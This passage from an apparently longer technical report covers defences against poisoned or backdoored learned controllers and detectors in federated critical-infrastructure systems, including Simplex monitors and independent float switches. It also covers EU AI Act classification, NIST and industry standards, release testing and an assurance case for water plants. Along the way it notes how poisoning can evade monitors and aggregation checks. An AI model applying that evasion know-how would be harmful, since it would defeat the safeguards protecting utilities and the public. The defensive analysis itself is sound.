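A corrupted controller might not keep to the usual inflow, however. If it could open every inlet and shut the outlet, the net inflow might reach 12 cubic metres an hour and the level would rise by 6 metres an hour. The same limit would then leave only two minutes, and the tank would overflow before the valve had closed. Engineers therefore have to set the distance $h$ below the overflow point from the largest net inflow $Q_{\max}$ that the controller could cause, the cross-section $A$ and the response time $t$:

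$$h \ge \frac{Q_{\max}}{A}\,t = \frac{12}{2} \times 0.05 = 0.3\ \text{m}$$

The monitor also needs a trustworthy reading. If an intruder makes a nearly full tank look half empty, a monitor that uses the same sensor as the learned controller won't act. Al-Eryani proves that if an attacker controls enough of a monitor's measurements, safe and unsafe courses of events can produce identical readings, which no monitor can tell apart. But in the idealised case without sensor noise, the monitor still works if the measurements the attacker can't reach are enough to determine the state, even if all the others are corrupted. This supports giving the tank a separate float switch that cuts power to the inlet pump directly, without using the plant's network.

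Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. In the traditional Simplex design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's own version returns control after the danger has passed and retrains the neural controller. Automatic return makes sense after an ordinary mistake, but a poisoned controller could repeatedly bring the tank to its limit, so requiring an engineer's approval seems safer.

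### A learned controller on a real rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a small physical rover. They trained a neural network in simulation to steer it along a corridor about two metres wide. A single computer board ran two isolated virtual machines. One contained the neural network and was connected to the internet. The other contained the monitor and backup controller, had no internet access, and was the only one that could operate the motors. An intruder who took over the neural network could therefore request a speed but could not operate the motors directly.

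The monitor used a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and ignored the camera because certified lidar is more dependable. It divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover to 1.5 metres a second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre a second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

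When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond measuring period. In a simulated attack, they doubled the neural network's output, which raised the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres a second. The rover swerved more than usual, and the monitor slowed it at the bends and on part of the straight. It reached the end of the course, about 20 metres away, without needing an emergency stop.

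They also used the design to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven arm. The monitor calculated how close the pendulum was to a state where the backup could no longer recover it. After a strong push, the neural network made the pendulum less stable, so the monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pendulum and returned control to the neural network.

These tests show that the design can work on real hardware with a learned controller, but the attack was mild. Nesti and colleagues say that it might not count as a proper cyberattack, and a poisoned network could do worse than go too fast. They also made the side zones narrower than ideal, because wider ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the corridor. Neither neural network came from federated learning, but the envelope works the same way however the controller went wrong.

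Another Simplex system kept a mobile robot safe when researchers deliberately introduced faults, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They tested it in simulation and on physical hardware, with a controller trained by imitation learning.

### Harm that stays within the limits

An envelope can act only when a measured quantity approaches a limit. A lidar monitor could stop a car that a backdoor was steering towards a wall. If the backdoor steered the car into an empty oncoming lane, the lidar would detect no obstacle until another car arrived. To prevent this, the monitor would also need a trustworthy source for the lane's position.

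A detector that misses an intrusion is even harder to guard against in this way. It outputs "normal", and the plant's pressures and levels really are normal while the intruder is only copying passwords and studying the network. Physical limits would therefore not catch the intruder, though an independent local detector might.

Limits on a model's output also fail to stop a forecast that is plausible but wrong. In the earlier example, a corrupted model predicted household demand of 160 megawatts when the true figure was 200. If demand on similar evenings has ranged from 150 to 250 megawatts, both numbers would fall within a limit based on that range. The grid's protective equipment would respond only once supply fell short, possibly by disconnecting customers. The mislabelled harmonic that slowly heats a transformer could also go unnoticed, unless someone has fitted a temperature limit.

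Some equipment has no harmless fallback. Shutting an inlet valve protects a tank for a while, but the customers it supplies may eventually run out of water. Disconnecting a microgrid can leave homes without electricity. An attacker who cannot push the system past its limits may still push it near them repeatedly, forcing the backup to take over. Al-Eryani notes that an attacker who can reach the switching point controls the switch. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing a backup that keeps a basic service running, such as a fixed pump schedule, instead of one that shuts everything down.

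The envelope still helps when the detector has failed. If the poisoned detector misses an intruder who then opens the inlet valve to flood the tank, the float switch will cut off the pump. To flood the tank, the intruder would also have to disable the switch, which is difficult to do remotely if the switch has no network connection.

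## What laws, guidance and safety standards require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these safeguards, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which may not include a shared intrusion detector. Security agencies' guidance and industry standards cover more systems, but most address a single operator and its suppliers rather than several operators training a model together.

### Which shared models count as high-risk

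Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, including as a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment.

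The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Under the draft guidelines, the infrastructure entry applies narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the operator must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. If only six of the ten utilities in a federation had that status, the shared model would be high-risk only at those six, although a corrupted update from any of the other four would reach all ten.

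The table applies the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) to models from the earlier experiments. Its entries are interpretations of the draft, which is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Shared model | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Household demand forecast | Not high-risk | The draft excludes demand forecasting when other systems handle safety |
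| Gateway detector that watches network traffic | Not high-risk | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Water-plant detector that watches levels and flows | Unclear | It could serve cybersecurity, safety or both |
| Microgrid agent that decides when to disconnect | Probably high-risk | It acts directly on the electricity supply |
| Vehicle path predictor | Mostly outside the Act's own requirements | Vehicle approval laws are to adopt similar ones |

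The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which sets out the draft's examples, also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes from the high-risk category. According to the page, a malfunction could disrupt the electricity supply, but there is no direct link between the system and the harm. The 40-megawatt shortfall in the earlier example could therefore come from a model that is not classified as high-risk. The draft is two months older than the amendment, so the final guidelines may define the category differently.

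### A detector of attacks or of dangerous conditions

Recital 55, an explanatory passage of the Act, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The Commission's example is a system that monitors traffic on a grid operator's communication network, alerts security staff, and works independently of the systems that control the grid. The detectors on factory and household gateways fit this description well.

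The water-plant detector is harder to classify. It is meant to detect cyberattacks, but it does so by reading tank levels, flows and pump states, so it might raise the same alarm if a valve jammed and a tank began to overflow. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include an AI sensor for monitoring water pressure, which does much the same job.

In two of the Commission's electricity examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The distinction is fine, because an operator who checks an anomaly may well then decide whether to shut something down.

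Whether the high-risk rules apply depends largely on the provider's own documents. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A federation that described its detector only as a security tool would probably stay outside the rules. If it also promised warnings of overflowing tanks, the same software, with the same exposure to poisoning, would probably come within them.

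A regulator could still argue that a detector corrupted to miss attacks endangers people, because the amended Act covers any AI system whose failure would do that. The counterargument is that the intruder causes the danger and the detector only fails to report it, as is true of most security tools. The exclusion seems likely to apply to a detector that staff use only for security. A water utility that also relies on the alarms to keep its process safe should plan to comply.

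### What Article 15 would require of a federated model

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and the provider must declare the accuracy and the measures used. For a federation, the choice of measure matters more than the declared number. Poisoning left the SWaT detector's F1 almost unchanged, so a declared F1 score would have remained correct after the attack. Recall for each type of attack would be more informative.

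The article suggests achieving robustness through backups and fail-safe plans, which would include a safety envelope. It also requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such a loop as a model's outputs influencing the data it later receives. Detectors that retrain only on readings that raised no alarm have this problem, because anything they miss is later used as normal training data.

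The article's security provision requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An intruder who hijacks a utility's training computer fits that description. A utility that deliberately sends bad updates is harder to classify this way, because the federation authorised it to take part. It could still count as unauthorised if its permission covered only honest updates, but the article leaves this unclear.

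The article's definitions leave a similar gap. It describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, which covers a plant that trains on recorded attacks. It describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". An altered update does not clearly count as a pre-trained component, although the shared model that participants receive at the start of each round might. The general duty to resist outside manipulation probably still covers a hijacked participant's update.

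Article 10 also requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A coordinator that never sees the data cannot check this. The physics check with a zero-knowledge proof could supply part of the evidence. Each utility could also certify its own records, but a certificate from a compromised utility would provide little assurance.

The amendment also gives providers another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the Article 15 requirements if its declaration of conformity covers them. A federation using this route should check that the declaration addresses poisoned updates as well as passwords and software patches.

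### Which systems each date governs

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply to safety components in water or electricity supply from 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems that are high-risk through the product laws in Annex I, such as safety components of medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

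Even after the later date, only a few of the Act's provisions will apply directly to vehicles, aircraft and some other products, and Article 15 is not among them. The laws on those products are to include equivalent requirements. The amendment added machinery to this group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and these would cover a safety component that uses machine learning in a factory machine.

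Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect municipal water departments. The amendment does not specify whether updating a federated model's parameters counts as a significant design change. A detector that entered service in November 2027 and trained every night would have different parameters by the following spring, but the same architecture, inputs and purpose.

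### Who is the provider when ten utilities train one model

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. The definitions listed by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, describe the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself. If ten utilities train a shared model, who counts as the provider therefore depends on how they organise the federation.

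If a sector body runs the coordinator and supplies the detector under its own name, it is the provider. The utilities are then "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system, and have lighter duties. Without such a body, if each utility installs the result under its own name, each may be a provider. Each of the ten would then have to vouch for the whole model, though it had contributed only about a tenth of the training and might never have seen the other utilities' updates.

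A utility can also become a provider unintentionally. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Training its copy of the detector further on local data, as some personalised designs require, might count as such a modification. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failure modes and allow access for testing, and since the amendment it can be fined for failing to do so.

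The same article requires a written agreement between a provider and any third party that supplies a model, component or service for the system. Utilities that send updates arguably count as suppliers, so a careful provider would sign an agreement with each of them. It could require them to keep logs, report intrusions promptly and open sealed updates after an incident. The duty does not cover tools published under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models, so a federation built on an open-source platform would have to do its own testing of the aggregation code.

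Naming one body as provider seems better, because someone must have the authority to refuse a release or exclude a member. However, this also makes that body's coordinator a more valuable target for attackers.

### What security agencies ask of operators

The December 2025 principles from CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies in Europe, Canada and New Zealand are not legally binding. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, judge whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. People remain responsible for safety regardless of the model's output.

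The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access to that network. Federated learning follows only part of this advice, because the telemetry stays inside the plant but every training round brings in a new model. A plant could train on a separate computer that receives copies of the telemetry and cannot send anything back to the controllers. An engineer would then test each new detector and install it by hand.

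Under the principles, operators should also ask vendors where their products contain AI. This matters for federated learning because a manufacturer could train a shared model on its customers' pump controllers, and a water plant might unknowingly join the federation by accepting a routine software update. Procurement contracts should require the manufacturer to disclose such training and let the customer opt out.

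NIST's 2025 taxonomy is a reference work that imposes no duties, but it describes the threat more precisely than the AI Act. It calls update poisoning "model poisoning", notes that most research on it concerns federated learning, and covers both untargeted and targeted attacks by compromised participants. It also uses the term for poisoned models from suppliers, which is closer to the Act's meaning. A contract that promises protection against "model poisoning" should therefore state which meaning it uses.

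NIST lists robust aggregation as a defence but cautions that a motivated attacker can design updates to satisfy the rule. Clipping and differential privacy provide partial protection but usually reduce accuracy. These limits are consistent with the experiments, and they mean that an operator cannot meet NIST's concerns just by naming its aggregation rule.

### Three industry standards

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for securing industrial control systems. Its parts address operators, system integrators and component manufacturers. Engineers group a plant's equipment by security needs into zones and control the connections between zones, which the standard calls conduits. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 guards against accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

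In a water federation, the training computer could have its own zone, with one conduit to the coordinator and another that only receives telemetry. The standard's requirements on identity, passwords and restricted data flow would have addressed several weaknesses that the attackers exploited in Poland. Meeting them makes it harder to hijack a participant but does not show whether an authenticated participant's update is sound, so an update with a valid signature can still carry a backdoor through a well-protected conduit.

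ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a fault, as when a camera misreads a scene. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers must specify, check and maintain data sets, much as they do software. A carmaker that trained its path predictor in customers' cars could specify the data it wanted but could not inspect what the cars had used. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so a carmaker would need both standards to deal with the coloured square.

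UL 4600 covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe, and keep it up to date as the product and its surroundings change. An independent assessor examines the safety case, but the standard doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark. Of the three standards, UL 4600 is the most useful model for a federation, although water plants are outside its main subject.

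### Approving a model that changes every night

An assessor normally approves a particular version of a product. If a shared model changes after every training round, the version in use will soon be one that nobody has assessed. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Recital 128 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider planned the changes and the original assessment covered them.

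A federation could use this exception by fixing the architecture, inputs, membership and aggregation rule, and stating how far the model's performance may vary. Poorly chosen limits could allow poisoning. If the plan had allowed F1 to vary by 0.01, for example, the poisoning in the SWaT experiment would have counted as an approved change. The plan should apply the limits to each dangerous scenario separately and specify who stops the training when a result falls outside them.

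Third parties would rarely check such a plan. Under the Act, only biometric systems among those in Annex III currently involve independent assessment bodies, so providers of water or electricity systems assess their own. In a federation, the utilities could therefore be approving their own shared detector.

Frequent releases also weaken the statistical evidence. In the earlier calculation, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 trials. Suppose a federation releases a version every month, and each has a failure rate of 1% in some scenario. If it runs 299 fresh trials on each, the chance that at least one of the twelve passes is

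$$1 - (1 - 0.99^{299})^{12} \approx 0.46$$

To keep that chance below 5% over $k$ releases, it is enough to run $n$ trials on each, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/k)}{\ln 0.99}$$

| Releases a year | Trials per scenario for each release | Trials per scenario in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 12 | 546 | 6,552 |
| 365 | 886 | 323,390 |

A simulator could run that many trials, but recorded attacks are too few even for one release. The simplest solution is to separate training from release. The federation can train as often as needed, but every few months it freezes a version, tests it and approves only that version. Each site checks that the digital fingerprint of the file it receives matches the approved one. The detector then adapts more slowly when a plant's signals drift, but a site can adjust its alarm threshold between releases if the approval specifies by how much.

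### An assurance case for ten water plants

An assurance case applies the idea of UL 4600's safety case to any system in a stated use. Here the system is an intrusion detector that ten water plants train together, and the top claim is that no single corrupted participant can cause an unsafe state or leave every site unable to detect intrusions. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence so far | Gap |
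|---|---|---|
| The detector cannot operate equipment | It only raises alarms, and each plant can verify its connections | Staff may shut down a plant because of a false alarm |
| Independent devices keep each plant within safe limits | Calculations for a tank, and hardware tests on a rover and a pendulum | No test with a corrupted model at a water plant |
| One participant cannot teach the detector to ignore an attack | With three malicious participants in ten, FLTrust limited the loss to 2 points on SWaT data | All the data came from one plant, and ten plants would differ |
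| Release tests reject a detector that misses a known attack | Statistical methods set the number of trials | Few recorded attacks, and no way to test for an unknown trigger |
| Every site has a detector that other participants cannot influence | Training it locally ensures this | Nobody has measured whether it catches what the shared one misses |
| One intrusion corrupts only one participant | Plants can audit passwords, contractors and suppliers | The Polish farms shared weaknesses, and the coordinator is a common target |

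The first half of the top claim is easier to support. An engineer can trace every cable from the computer that runs the detector, then lift the float switch in each tank and time how long the pump takes to stop. Neither check depends on how the model was trained. But tank overflow is only one hazard, and a plant that adds chlorine also needs an independent limit on the dose, with its own sensor. The safety case is incomplete until the engineers have listed every such hazard.

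A corrupted participant might also make the detector raise a false alarm at all ten plants at once. If each plant's instructions were to stop supplying water after an alarm, the detector could cause harm even without controlling any valves. The instructions should require a second, independent sign of trouble before anyone cuts off the supply.

For the second half, the evidence on aggregation is weaker than it looks. The SWaT tests were harder than the claim requires because they included three malicious participants instead of one, but easier because all the data came from one plant. Nothing ensured that an update was computed from the data that passed the physics check. The federation also can't multiply the success rates of the aggregation rule, the physics check and the release test as though they failed independently, because an attacker who builds an update to resemble honest ones makes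 it more likely to pass all three.

Protection depends mostly on the local detectors, because a corrupted partner cannot reach them. The evidence shows that these detectors would be independent, but not that they would detect attacks well. The shared SWaT detector caught about a fifth of the readings from the targeted attacks before anyone poisoned it, and a local one might do no better. A useful experiment would poison a detector shared by plants that really differ, then count how many of the hidden attacks the local detectors still catch.

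The top claim is also worded too loosely, because it would still be true if a corrupted update left nine of ten sites without a working detector. A better version is that no corrupted participant can leave any other site without a working detector. This version excludes the corrupted site itself, where an intruder may be able to switch off both detectors, and it requires a good local detector at every plant.

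Finally, the case has to name the events that would undermine it. UL 4600 calls for such indicators, which developers monitor after release. If a local detector catches an attack that the shared one classified as normal, or a float switch stops a pump that the plant's controller had left running, the federation should stop releasing new versions until it knows why.
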